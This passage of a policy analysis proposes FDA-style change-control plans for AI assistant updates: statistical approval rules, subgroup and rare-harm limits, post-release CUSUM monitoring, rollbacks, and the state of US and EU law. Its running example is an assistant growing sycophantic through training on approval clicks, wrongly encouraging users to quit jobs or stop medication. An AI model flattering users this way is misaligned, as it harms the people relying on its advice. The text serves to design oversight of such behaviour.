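| Policy | Versions slowly get worse: final sensitivity | Versions improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final sensitivity | Versions improve as data accumulate: average over the period |
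|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Reset failed in the first scenario, where it let through about nine successive updates and performance fell by over 7 points. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly in the second scenario, where the program had improved a great deal on its weak original version and Baseline let the company undo much of that improvement. BAC and BABR did well in both scenarios because they compare each update with every previously approved version.

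In the third scenario, all the policies that accepted updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but BAC took longer to get there, accepting about two updates on average while Blind accepted 38. Sensitivity over the whole period averaged almost 10 points lower under BAC than under Blind, so patients would have spent months with a worse program than the company could have given them. BAC averaged only 1.5 points lower than Reset, which also tests updates. In a further scenario, where every new version was 4 points better than the last, BAC averaged 75.3% and Reset 77.1%.

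Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic rules cannot control errors indefinitely without blocking a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. A change plan for an AI assistant with periodic re-review would have the same structure, though the developer would probably need the experts more often.

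### When users and their questions change

These results mostly assume that the patients stay the same. In one test, the simulated conditions shifted so much that a version could look better one month and worse the next. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version without updates.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a method called learning-to-approve. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The program may also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, for instance by referring the patient to a human expert. If conditions change only gradually, the method keeps the average loss below the abstention penalty plus a margin.

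In four simulations, no single fixed strategy was always best, but a version of learning-to-approve that drew on twelve strategies matched or beat the best fixed one each time. Feng also tested the method on a program that predicted deaths, using ten years of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. When the program was left unchanged, its average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Learning-to-approve kept the loss at about 0.08 and moved steadily toward accepting every update, which was the best strategy for those data.

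The method would be hard to use on an assistant. It tracks a single score and needs the right answer for every case, which nobody has when a user asks whether to quit a job. Abstaining is also less useful. The assistant could send difficult conversations back to the January version, but Feng points out that a locked program isn't safe either when conditions change.

The plan can handle part of the problem by running the January version and the candidate on the same up-to-date conversations. If the assistant has become popular with teenagers and the new conversations reflect this, the January version's rate might rise from 10% to 14%. The comparison is still fair, but a limit of 3 points above the January version would now permit 17%. So the plan also needs a ceiling on the candidate's rate, say 15%, regardless of the January version's rate.

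### Repeated looks and reused conversations

Testers can invalidate a test by checking the result repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports a simulation in which a tester who recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of updates that lay exactly at the limit. Methods designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%. A plan that fixes the sample size in advance also avoids the problem, provided the tester does not add conversations after a failure.

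A similar problem arises when a developer makes many candidates and tests them all on the registered conversations. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues ran a hundred harmful candidates through the same test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3% with the correction. The developer could instead use its own conversations to choose its favorite candidate and submit only that one.

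The reviewer's hidden conversations also become less reliable as a test with reuse, because the developer can adjust the next version after each result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, limits this problem by revealing only whether an update passed. Over twelve updates, the possible histories of passes and failures lead to at most 4,095 different tests. A tester could divide the permitted error among all of them, but few good updates would pass such strict tests. The paper's method lets more good updates through by reusing the error left over from successful tests and accounting for how similar successive versions are. A bare "fail" doesn't show the developer what to repair, but the reviewer could release the details once it retires a set of conversations.

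More recent work tries to cover a product's whole life. Lonkar gives each successive test a shrinking share of one error budget, so the total never exceeds 5% however many updates there are. The twelfth test gets 1/144 of the first one's share, so later tests need larger samples. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) caps the chance of ever releasing a version whose error rate is too high, and applies this to AI programs that analyze experiments. It tests each version on simulated data where the right conclusion is known, which isn't possible for advice on personal decisions.

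### Limiting change instead of harm

A limit on wrongful endorsement covers only the harms that the plan measures. Usama and Qadir, who cite FDA plans as a model, propose a broader limit. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect. The tester then counts how often the model's answers change on other inputs, without having to judge whether the changes are good or bad.

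Typical updates did badly on this test. When models were trained on medical questions, legal questions or a new rule for sorting news, only 7 to 36% of the resulting changes fell inside the declared area. For the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside that area moved by at most 1.3 points, yet 7 to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. Adding a training term that held the model close to its old answers reduced the spread of changes outside the declared area enough for many updates to pass.

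These results are for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions. On open-ended chat, the substance of 11 to 21% of answers changed when the researchers ran the same model with its requests grouped differently. With that much background variation, no update could pass a test that required individual answers to stay the same. Conversation is most of what an assistant does, so a change plan has to limit rates of harm across many conversations instead.

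The experiment suggests that the developer in the running example should report how many scripts switched from a good answer to a bad one, as well as the net change. A steady 10% could mean that nothing changed, or that the assistant stopped encouraging people who quit their jobs and started encouraging people who stop their medication.

### Whether one gain may pay for another loss

An update may make the assistant more accurate about medicine and law but less willing to tell users things they do not want to hear. The update could still raise a weighted total of the two scores and so count as an improvement. A plan meant to protect users should not let a gain in accuracy offset a loss in candor. If it did, the developer would look for gains that are easy to produce and use them to offset losses that increase its profits.

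Lonkar sets out a stricter rule. An update must achieve a worthwhile improvement on at least one main objective, stay within the margin on every protected measure, and meet certain fixed requirements that no score can offset. Requiring an improvement stops a developer from using up its allowance for no benefit to users, but it also adds a test that a small repair might fail because it doesn't measurably improve any score.

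Even with a margin on every measure, an update can still trade a loss on one measure for a gain on another. In the slow-decline scenario that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated, each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the roles alternating. Each update was permissible, but after every pair both scores were 1.25 points lower. A separate cumulative limit for each measure prevents this.

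Sometimes two kinds of welfare conflict. Suppose an update cuts wrongful endorsement from 10% to 6% but raises the share of sensible plans the assistant discourages by 5 percentage points. A fixed formula would handle this badly, because whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious the plans are and how firmly the assistant discourages them. The update should go to re-review, where the reviewer can accept the trade-off openly and give reasons.

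### Separate limits for vulnerable groups

The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment targeted 2% of users. If an update raised the rate of wrongful endorsement from 10% to 60% for a group of that size, the average over all users would rise by one percentage point and the update would pass.

The plan therefore needs a margin and a cumulative limit for each group it tests. The running example has six groups, since each of the three invented histories is tested among both teenagers and adults. Zhang and colleagues point out that when an update must pass for every group, the tester can use the ordinary 5% error rate for each. A harmful update has to pass the test for the group it harms, and testing more groups does not make that easier.

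But testing more groups makes a good update more likely to fail. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an update that changes nothing passes all six only 26% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the developer needs about 5,300 conversations per version in each group, or about 32,000 per version across all six. The example uses 50,000 for this reason, although even that is too few if the update is slightly worse for every group.

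Strict rules block updates when there is too little data. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average. For an AI assistant, this means choosing a few groups where there is serious reason for concern and collecting enough data to test each one properly. With fifty groups, the developer would either fail constantly or press for wider margins, even though the plan would look more protective.

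### Rare harms

A margin of 2 percentage points is too wide for a very rare harm. If an assistant gives instructions for suicide in one conversation out of 10,000, a 2-point rise would make such conversations about 200 times as common.

A suitable margin would be much smaller and would therefore require a very large sample. With the same formula, error and power as before, the developer would need roughly 124,000 conversations per version to show that a rate of 1 in 10,000 has not doubled. Even if the harm never occurs in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, so the developer would need about 30,000 conversations without the harm to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

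It is more practical to test situations in which the harm is likely. A few thousand scripts in which a desperate user presses for dangerous information may produce the harm often enough to compare two versions, although the resulting rate does not measure how often the harm occurs in ordinary use. For the most serious harms, the plan could drop the margin and send any confirmed instance in these scripts to re-review. The reviewer should check flagged cases by hand, because even a good automated judge will raise some false alarms across thousands of scripts.

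### Resetting the baseline

The January version will eventually become a poor baseline, because the developer may no longer be able to run it or a new base model may have gone through re-review. If the plan simply made the current version the new baseline, the loss so far would no longer count. An assistant at 12% could then lose 3 more points, which would be a slower form of bio-creep.

Lonkar requires a "bridge test" between the old baseline and the new one, with its own fresh sample and its own tolerance. The largest possible loss since the first baseline is then the current limit plus the tolerances allowed at each reset. With a 3-point limit and four yearly resets that each allow 1 point, the total could reach 7 points. Anyone can calculate this total in advance, but it is more than twice the original limit.

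The plan can keep the original limit by carrying the loss forward. Suppose the new baseline's observed rate is 12% and the bridge test puts its loss since January at no more than 2.3 points. The new version then starts with 0.7 points of the 3-point allowance. The developer can regain the rest by lowering the rate.

An improvement raises the opposite problem. If the June version really has reached 7%, making it the baseline would lower the limit from 13% to 10%, and the assistant could never again be worse than it was in January. But a developer that knows every improvement will tighten its limit may hold some back, or release them only when it has to. The plan could wait until the next re-review to change the baseline, so that one lucky result does not tighten the limit and the developer has time to show that the gain lasts.

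Bridge tests work only if they score both versions with the same measure on the same mix of conversations. When the reviewer changes the scoring rules or replaces the scripts, it should rerun the old baseline with the new rules or scripts before retiring that baseline. If the developer has not kept a working copy of the baseline, nobody can make that comparison, and the plan should treat the missing version as a reason for a full re-review.

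## Monitoring after release and triggering re-review

So far, the plan's limits have applied only before an update is released. Once the February version has passed its tests, many people start talking to it in ways the test scripts didn't cover.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Test scripts represent the users the developer had in mind. If unemployment later rises, more people may ask about debt, and the assistant may handle those questions worse than the ones in the scripts. The assistant's memory causes a similar problem, because its notes on a real user may be longer and more one-sided than any history a tester invents.

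Real conversations also run longer than test conversations, sometimes for hundreds of exchanges. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, conversations stopped at five exchanges, and most of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

An AI system's behavior can change without a new release. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) points out that adaptive medical algorithms can drift without any deliberate change by the manufacturer. An assistant's router can also drift if it keeps learning, and the assistant's answers may change when the web pages it searches change.

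### What the FDA asks for and what reports of harm miss

The FDA acknowledged in its *Request for Public Comment* on AI-enabled devices that the usual evaluations, which rely on past data and fixed benchmarks, are not designed to predict behavior in changing real-world conditions. The appendix to the FDA's guidance on change control plans includes questions about how a company will track adverse events for each update, how it will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, and whether it has criteria for a rollback. But the guidance leaves the measures, sample sizes and thresholds to the manufacturer.

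Separate draft guidance describes performance monitoring plans, which include methods for detecting changes, looking for their causes and deploying corrections, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The agency has less experience with ongoing monitoring than this guidance might suggest. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that most FDA guidance on real-world evidence concerns one-time studies. Device makers may also resist new duties. Industry groups told the FDA that existing controls are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

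Those controls include a public database of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. *AEGIS* cites a later review by Babic and colleagues, who found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device. They judged the system insufficient for assessing safety, partly because a gradual decline in performance does not count as an adverse event. If an alarm's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, it misses five more of every 100 emergencies, but each one looks like an ordinary miss. Likewise, a user who receives one flattering answer can't tell that the rate of such answers has risen from 10% to 12%. Reports of individual harm are still useful for detecting sudden, severe failures, but detecting a slow decline requires counting failures regularly.

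### A monitoring system for medical AI

AEGIS is an attempt to turn monitoring into fixed rules. One module manages the data, another calculates scores for performance, fairness and drift, and a third uses those scores to make decisions. The data module keeps a fixed test set that is never used for training. Each new batch of patient data first serves as a test, then joins the training data for the next version after experts check its labels.

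The researchers tried the system on a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The decision module applied these rules to each new version in order, with a separate alarm for the version already in use:

| Output | Main conditions in the sepsis trial |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65%, or another safety minimum missed |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, or more than 1.5 points below a fixed reference |
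| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm | The version in use falls below a minimum on new patients, does clearly worse on them than on the fixed set, or faces a shift in over 90% of inputs |

The trial used records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital. The system approved the first six versions. The researchers then deliberately introduced problems. Data from a second hospital led to a conditional approval, and a drop in sensitivity from the reference value of 72.3% to 70.2% led to clinical review. After they corrupted a large batch of data, sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and the system rejected the new version and raised the alarm about the old one.

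These results mainly confirm that the software follows its rules, but one is worrying. After sending one version to clinical review, the system approved the next even though its sensitivity was slightly lower, at 69.7%. That version's incoming data were distorted enough to set off the alarm, and the system apparently then set aside the comparison with the reference. A simpler configuration in the same paper would have sent that version to clinicians. For an assistant, an alarm about the current version should never lower the standard for its replacement.

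A more realistic test used no artificial changes and measured whether the system could distinguish patients of the two hospitals. At the preset threshold, it raised no false alarms in 100 same-hospital batches, but it missed every shift in batches of 100 patients. It detected 11% of shifts in batches of 200 and all of them in batches of 500.

The researchers also ran 12 updates of a program that outlines brain tumors on scans. The system rejected the last five because they scored lower on the fixed set than the best released version. Yet the four that were also tested on new scans each scored at least 0.90 out of 1, while the released version had scored 0.892 on an earlier batch. The rule compared averages without allowing for chance, so it may have blocked versions that were just as good.

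AEGIS has not yet run in a working hospital. It detects changes in the inputs but not in how the inputs relate to the disease, and its thresholds are only illustrative. Its drift score would be hard to apply to conversations, which have no fixed list of measurements like temperature and blood pressure. Its separation of two decisions does carry over, since a developer has to decide both whether the next version is good enough to release and whether the current one is still good enough to keep.

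### Releasing an update in stages

In the running example, 100,000 people a week describe a harmful plan to the assistant, or about 14,300 a day. The developer could first give the February version to 1% of users for three days. That would yield about 430 relevant conversations, enough to detect a jump from 10% to 20% but not a rise of one or two percentage points.

It could then extend the update to 15% of users for two weeks. If the update does raise wrongful endorsement by two points, about 430 more people would receive bad encouragement in the first ten days, compared with about 2,900 if everyone got the update at once.

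Another 15% of users, chosen at random, stay on the old version as a comparison group, even after the general release, until the next update begins. If the rate rises only among people with the new version, the update is the likely cause. If it rises in both groups, the cause is probably a change in the users, their questions, or something the groups share, such as a search tool. A rise in both groups still matters because the plan also sets an absolute ceiling of 15% on the rate.

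Members of the comparison group are at a real disadvantage because they wait longer for improvements, so they should still get urgent safety fixes. The developer must not let people choose their group, because those who like the new version's manner would choose it and the groups would no longer be comparable.

### Scoring a daily sample

Each day, a classifier picks out conversations in which someone describes a type of plan on the registered list. A judge model then scores the whole conversations, including long ones, and people check some of its verdicts. The developer should take no more than one conversation per user per day, so that one heavy user cannot skew the result. It also has to rescore old conversations whenever it changes the judge model.

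The rate in real conversations will probably differ from the 10% on the scripts, so the developer needs a few stable weeks to measure it before the alarm can work. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses 10% for real conversations too.

### Working out the alarm

With 1,000 scored conversations a day and a true rate of 10%, the standard error of the daily rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Daily results between 8% and 12% are therefore normal, and a single bad day is weak evidence that the true rate has changed.

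A cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses over many days. If xₜ is the percentage on day t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10 − 0.47)

The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds 4.74. The 0.47 subtracted each day is half a standard error, following the rule in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to subtract half the shift one wants to catch. The 4.74 threshold is five standard errors, a common setting. If the first three days give 10.9%, 11.6% and 9.8%, the total goes to 0.43, then 1.56, then down to 0.89. If the true rate rises to 10.95%, the total grows by about 0.47 a day on average and crosses the threshold after roughly ten days.

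The statistics software company JMP publishes average detection times for these settings. The table applies them to the example and compares them with those of a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a single day's result is more than three standard errors from normal.

| True rise in the rate | Days to alarm, cumulative sum | Days to alarm, single-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
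| 0.24 points | 139 | 281 |
| 0.47 points | 38 | 155 |
| 0.95 points | 10.4 | 44 |
| 1.9 points | 4.0 | 6.3 |

Another software company, SigmaXL, gives the same figures of 465 and 10.4 days and describes a version that starts the total halfway to the threshold. If the rise is there from the beginning, this version catches it in 6.4 days instead of 10.4, but gives a false alarm every 430 days instead of every 465. That suits the days just after a release, when a new problem is most likely.

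Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, tested such charts on a breast cancer program in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They ran 100 cancer-free exams a day through the program, then began filtering the images on day 61, which raised its specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. With the settings above, the chart detected the change after about four days on average. When they simulated a smaller change, a less sensitive chart lengthened the time between false alarms from 404 to 8,197 days but took 184 days to detect the change instead of 27.

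Comparing two groups of users takes more data, because chance affects both daily figures. To keep the standard error of the difference at 0.95 points, the developer needs 2,000 scored conversations a day from each group. Each group in the example contains 15% of users and supplies about 2,100 scored conversations a day.

### False alarms and slow rises

JMP's figure of 465 days between false alarms is for a chart that detects both rises and falls. A chart that detects only rises averages about 930 days, which still means a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the developer tracks three behaviors separately in teenagers and adults, it has six charts and can expect a false alarm from one of them about every five months. Raising the threshold to seven standard errors would lengthen that interval to about three years, but a rise of 0.95 points would then take 14 days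 to detect instead of ten. Each chart would also need its own 1,000 conversations a day.

The plan should fix these settings in advance, because managers will want a higher threshold after two false alarms. Prathapan has presented a tool that calculates the settings and expected detection delay from an acceptable false-alarm rate. A reviewer could use the same method to show a developer how much longer users would be exposed to a problem if there were fewer alarms.

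Slow rises are still hard to catch. A rise of a quarter of a point takes an average of 139 days to detect, so a developer that restarted its chart with each monthly update would usually miss it. The developer should keep one chart running across updates and compare results with the January rate.

### Three triggers for re-review

An alarm shows that the rate has probably risen, but the rise may still be within the 3 points the plan allows. A change outside the plan and a serious incident call for different evidence and different speeds. A plan might set these deadlines:

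| Trigger | Immediate step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A limit crossed | Stop the rollout on the day of the alarm | Confirm within three days; if the version fails, roll back within 24 hours and send it to re-review |
| A change outside the plan | Switch the change off within 24 hours of discovering it | Re-review before switching it on again |
| A serious incident | Save the records and tell the reviewer within 24 hours | Targeted tests within a week; rollback or repair depending on the results |

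To confirm that a limit has been crossed, the developer could score 10,000 conversations for each version and repeat the non-inferiority test. Hardly anyone still uses the January version, so the developer would have to run it on the openings of recent conversations, with a simulated user continuing them. With samples of this size, the allowance for chance is about 0.7 points, so an observed rise of 2.5 points would fail the 3-point limit. If the developer has no clear result after three days, it should roll back anyway, because otherwise it could keep a profitable version in service by testing slowly. A day is a realistic deadline for the rollback, since OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about that long.

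A developer should switch off a change that falls outside the plan even if nobody has shown that it causes harm. For example, if the developer starts training its router on approval clicks without telling the reviewer, it should switch that change off even if every score stays within its limit, because the reviewer never examined that source of risk. If good scores excused the breach, developers would release changes before seeking review. The FDA likewise treats a deviation from an authorized plan as a violation even if the device works well.

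A serious incident might be a suicide attempt after the assistant encouraged it, or a hospital stay after it praised someone for stopping medication. A single case doesn't show how often such harm occurs, and with hundreds of millions of users, some will come to harm whichever version is running. But one transcript can reveal a failure that no script covered. The developer should recreate the situation several hundred times on both the current version and the previous one. A rollback helps if only the current version fails. If both fail, the assistant needs a repair, and the developer can block that type of answer in the meantime.

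### What a rollback does to users

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

Both times, people lost a version they had known for a long time. A rollback ten days after release should hurt less because it returns people to the version they are used to, and with a staged release most people never notice it. A rollback after a year would be much more like the loss of GPT-4o. Fast detection therefore protects users who become attached to a version as well as those getting bad advice.

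Users' attachment to a harmful version cannot be a reason to keep it, because then the assistant that people depended on most would be the hardest to correct. But their attachment should affect how the developer corrects it. The developer can avoid switching versions in the middle of a conversation and keep the tone people like while removing the harmful encouragement. It can also send only high-stakes conversations to the old version, which disturbs fewer people but changes the assistant's manner just when someone is upset.

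The old version will also read whatever the new one saved to memory. If the February version saved a note that the woman "has decided to resign and needs support", the January version may keep encouraging her to resign. The developer should mark notes from the affected period and have the assistant check them with the user before relying on them.

An assistant's developer should notify users in the product of what went wrong and between which dates. In the appendix to its guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and tell those patients if the difference matters clinically. The developer could do something similar for the most serious cases. If the assistant praised someone for stopping medication, the developer should tell that person the answer was wrong, even if the message is unwelcome. For most other conversations, a general notice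 is enough, and a personal one might alarm people by showing that the developer had examined their private messages.

### Who sees the data

If only the developer sees the daily figures, it can notice a rise and delay responding. The reviewer should therefore receive the counts, charts and engagement figures automatically, at the same time as the developer's staff. The reviewer can then check them against its own hidden tests without seeing anyone's conversations.

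The counts will miss some conversations. A developer may have promised not to examine temporary chats or the chats of users who have opted out, and people may choose those settings for their most sensitive questions. The reviewer should at least know what share of use the sample leaves out and whether that share is growing.

The public could receive less detailed data at a later date, such as quarterly rates, along with every confirmed alarm and the developer's response. Publishing every unconfirmed alarm would embarrass developers over alarms that chance alone produces every few months, and would give them a reason to ask for a less sensitive chart.

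## Who would review the plan, and under what law

The reviewer's duties under the plan include approving the baseline, keeping the hidden test conversations, and examining any update that crosses a limit. No US law appoints such a reviewer for general AI assistants or requires developers to cooperate with one.

### The duty that assistants do not have

Device makers accept FDA plans because an authorized plan lets them make the listed changes without filing a new submission for each one. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes re-approval as slow and extremely expensive. Small start-ups struggle most with the cost, so they may delay updates longer than they should.

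OpenAI and Anthropic have no such duty, so either company could retrain its assistant on users' clicks of approval and release the result without asking anyone. A plan would subject them to extra tests, more disclosure and limits they could be punished for crossing, without saving them any work. Most makers of AI medical devices have no plan, even though one would save them work, so developers of assistants are unlikely to volunteer for one.

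A legislature could copy the FDA's arrangement by requiring outside review of every significant update and then exempting updates made under an authorized plan. It could also offer a different reward, such as protection in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of a state bill that offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Immunity would have been a strong incentive but a risky one, because a developer whose assistant passed every registered test would also have been immune from liability for harms that no test measured.

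The version of SB 813 that became law in September 2026 offers much less. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The provision covers harm from a system's "modification" as well as its development and use, so a developer sued over an update could point to an audit of that update. How much the audit would help is unclear, and a developer that expects few lawsuits over flattery would have little reason to pay for one.

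### When a chatbot is a medical device

Some assistants could come under the FDA's existing rules. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device partly by whether it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention mainly by the maker's claims in labeling, advertisements and other statements. ChatGPT does not become a device just because many people ask it about chest pain, any more than a search engine does when people look up their symptoms. Congress also excluded from the definition software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment.

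A developer could make its assistant meet the definition by advertising it as a treatment for depression or by adding a feature that checks photographs of moles for cancer. The developer would then need FDA authorization for that function and could request a change control plan along with it. The assistant's other functions would generally remain outside the definition. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves the definition's limits unclear for generative AI, but no plausible reading covers advice on whether to resign from a job.

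Developers also have good reason to avoid medical claims. McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, interviewed a software specialist at a medical device regulator, who said that a company could claim its product was "for monitoring all aspects of diabetes" but would need 20 years to collect enough evidence. An assistant that answers questions about every disease would need far more evidence. Its developer can avoid this process by stating that the product does not diagnose or treat anything, even if users ignore the statement.

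### What European law requires when a model changes

Other laws do cover changes to AI after release. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

| Law | What it requires when a developer changes a model | Status | Reach over sycophancy or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment after a "substantial modification" | Adopted, but these duties do not apply yet | Only for assistants sold for a high-risk use |
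| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Updated risk report if the change undermines the old one | Applies; signing the Code is voluntary | Possible, under "harmful manipulation" |
| California SB 53 | New transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model | In force since January 1, 2026 | None; its risk duties concern catastrophes |
| California SB 243 | Nothing specific to updates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Some protection, mostly for minors and users in crisis |
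| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; they regulate auditors | Signed September 9, 2026 | None directly, though auditors may assess any risk |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to SB 53's | RAISE takes effect January 1, 2027 | Apparently none |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to an FDA plan. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring credit and diagnosing disease. Before selling such a system, a company must show in an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 43(4) lets the company describe future changes in the first assessment,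 and those changes then do not count as substantial modifications.

McGarry and colleagues saw a contradiction in the 2021 draft of the Act, which defined a modification as any change that affects compliance but exempted the results of continued learning. The final definition mostly removes the contradiction by excluding planned changes. They also worried that small changes, each within the intended use, could together make a product unsafe. The final text does not settle this, because Article 43(4) sets no limit on cumulative change. An assistant could therefore go from 10% to 22% wrongful endorsement in planned steps unless the company's own documents prevented it.

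González and colleagues treat the European and US arrangements as variations on one idea. They note that neither defines what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. A company has to decide in advance how to weigh its measures, and what to do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.

A general assistant is a high-risk system only if its developer sells it for one of the listed uses, and the assessment would then cover that use. If a company sold an assistant for screening job applicants, for example, the assessor would examine whether it treats applicants fairly but not whether it flatters them.

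Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which assistants run. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must revise the report if a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and should generally do so before releasing a deliberate change. This resembles a duty to review updates, although the developer does the review.

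The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The last concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior across large populations or among important decision-makers. A regulator might argue that training an assistant on approval clicks amounts to harmful manipulation, but "strategic" fits badly when the developer makes the assistant flattering by accident.

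The AI Act also bans companies from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. The ban covers techniques that have this effect even if the company did not intend it, which helps because outsiders can seldom prove intent. But a regulator would still have to show that the technique was manipulative and that the harm was significant. A regulator might be able to show this for someone who stopped taking medication after the assistant praised the decision, but would find it very hard to show for a rise of one percentage point in bad encouragement.

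### What US states require

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin. The report includes the release date, the supported languages and the model's intended uses, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

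SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so a developer has to decide whether new training on user ratings qualifies. A new system prompt probably does not, because the duty applies to the model. The heavier duties on risk concern catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage through, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A flattering assistant might lead a million people into slightly worse decisions without causing such an incident.

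Like an FDA plan, SB 53 holds a company to a document the company wrote. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must write a safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if the developer does not follow it. Lawmakers could limit sycophancy the same way, but they would have to extend the required frameworks beyond catastrophic risk.

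California lawmakers considered regulating engagement directly. An early version of their companion chatbot bill included a duty to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 243*. Lawmakers appear to have replaced that clause with a duty to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, based on the marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 243*. Later amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to a California Legislature analysis.

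The engagement clause would have been hard to apply to an assistant. Almost any improvement encourages people to use a product more, so a developer could have broken the rule by making the assistant's answers better. But lawmakers did not replace it with a rule against harmful encouragement. The final law, part of which Sidley's *SB 243* reproduces, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. From July 1, 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. These requirements don't prevent an assistant from becoming a little more flattering every month.

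Newer California laws give children more protection. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 and AB 1709 on September 10, 2026. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, and AB 1709 prohibits addictive features on certain platforms for users under 16. The audits could give outsiders practice in testing chatbots for harm to users, but neither law protects an adult who wants to resign.

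The day before, Newsom had signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. It does not limit these organizations to catastrophic risk, so one could specialize in sycophancy. But the law states that no developer has to hire one.

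The software industry association BSA argued that California was acting too early, because the state did not generally require private companies to undergo AI audits and had not decided which uses needed them. The state will indeed license experts before giving anyone a reason to use them. But an audit requirement would not work without qualified auditors, and training them takes time.

The governor is now trying to speed this up. His September 18 order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), refers to attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to AI agents that defeated security measures. He published the resulting recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading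 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

These are proposals, and legislators could not introduce bills on them until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. If California required independent tests throughout deployment, it would create something close to the missing duty. A change plan could then relieve developers of part of that duty by letting them release listed updates on the basis of tests agreed in advance. The recommendations focus on catastrophic harm, so lawmakers would have to add sycophancy to the required tests.

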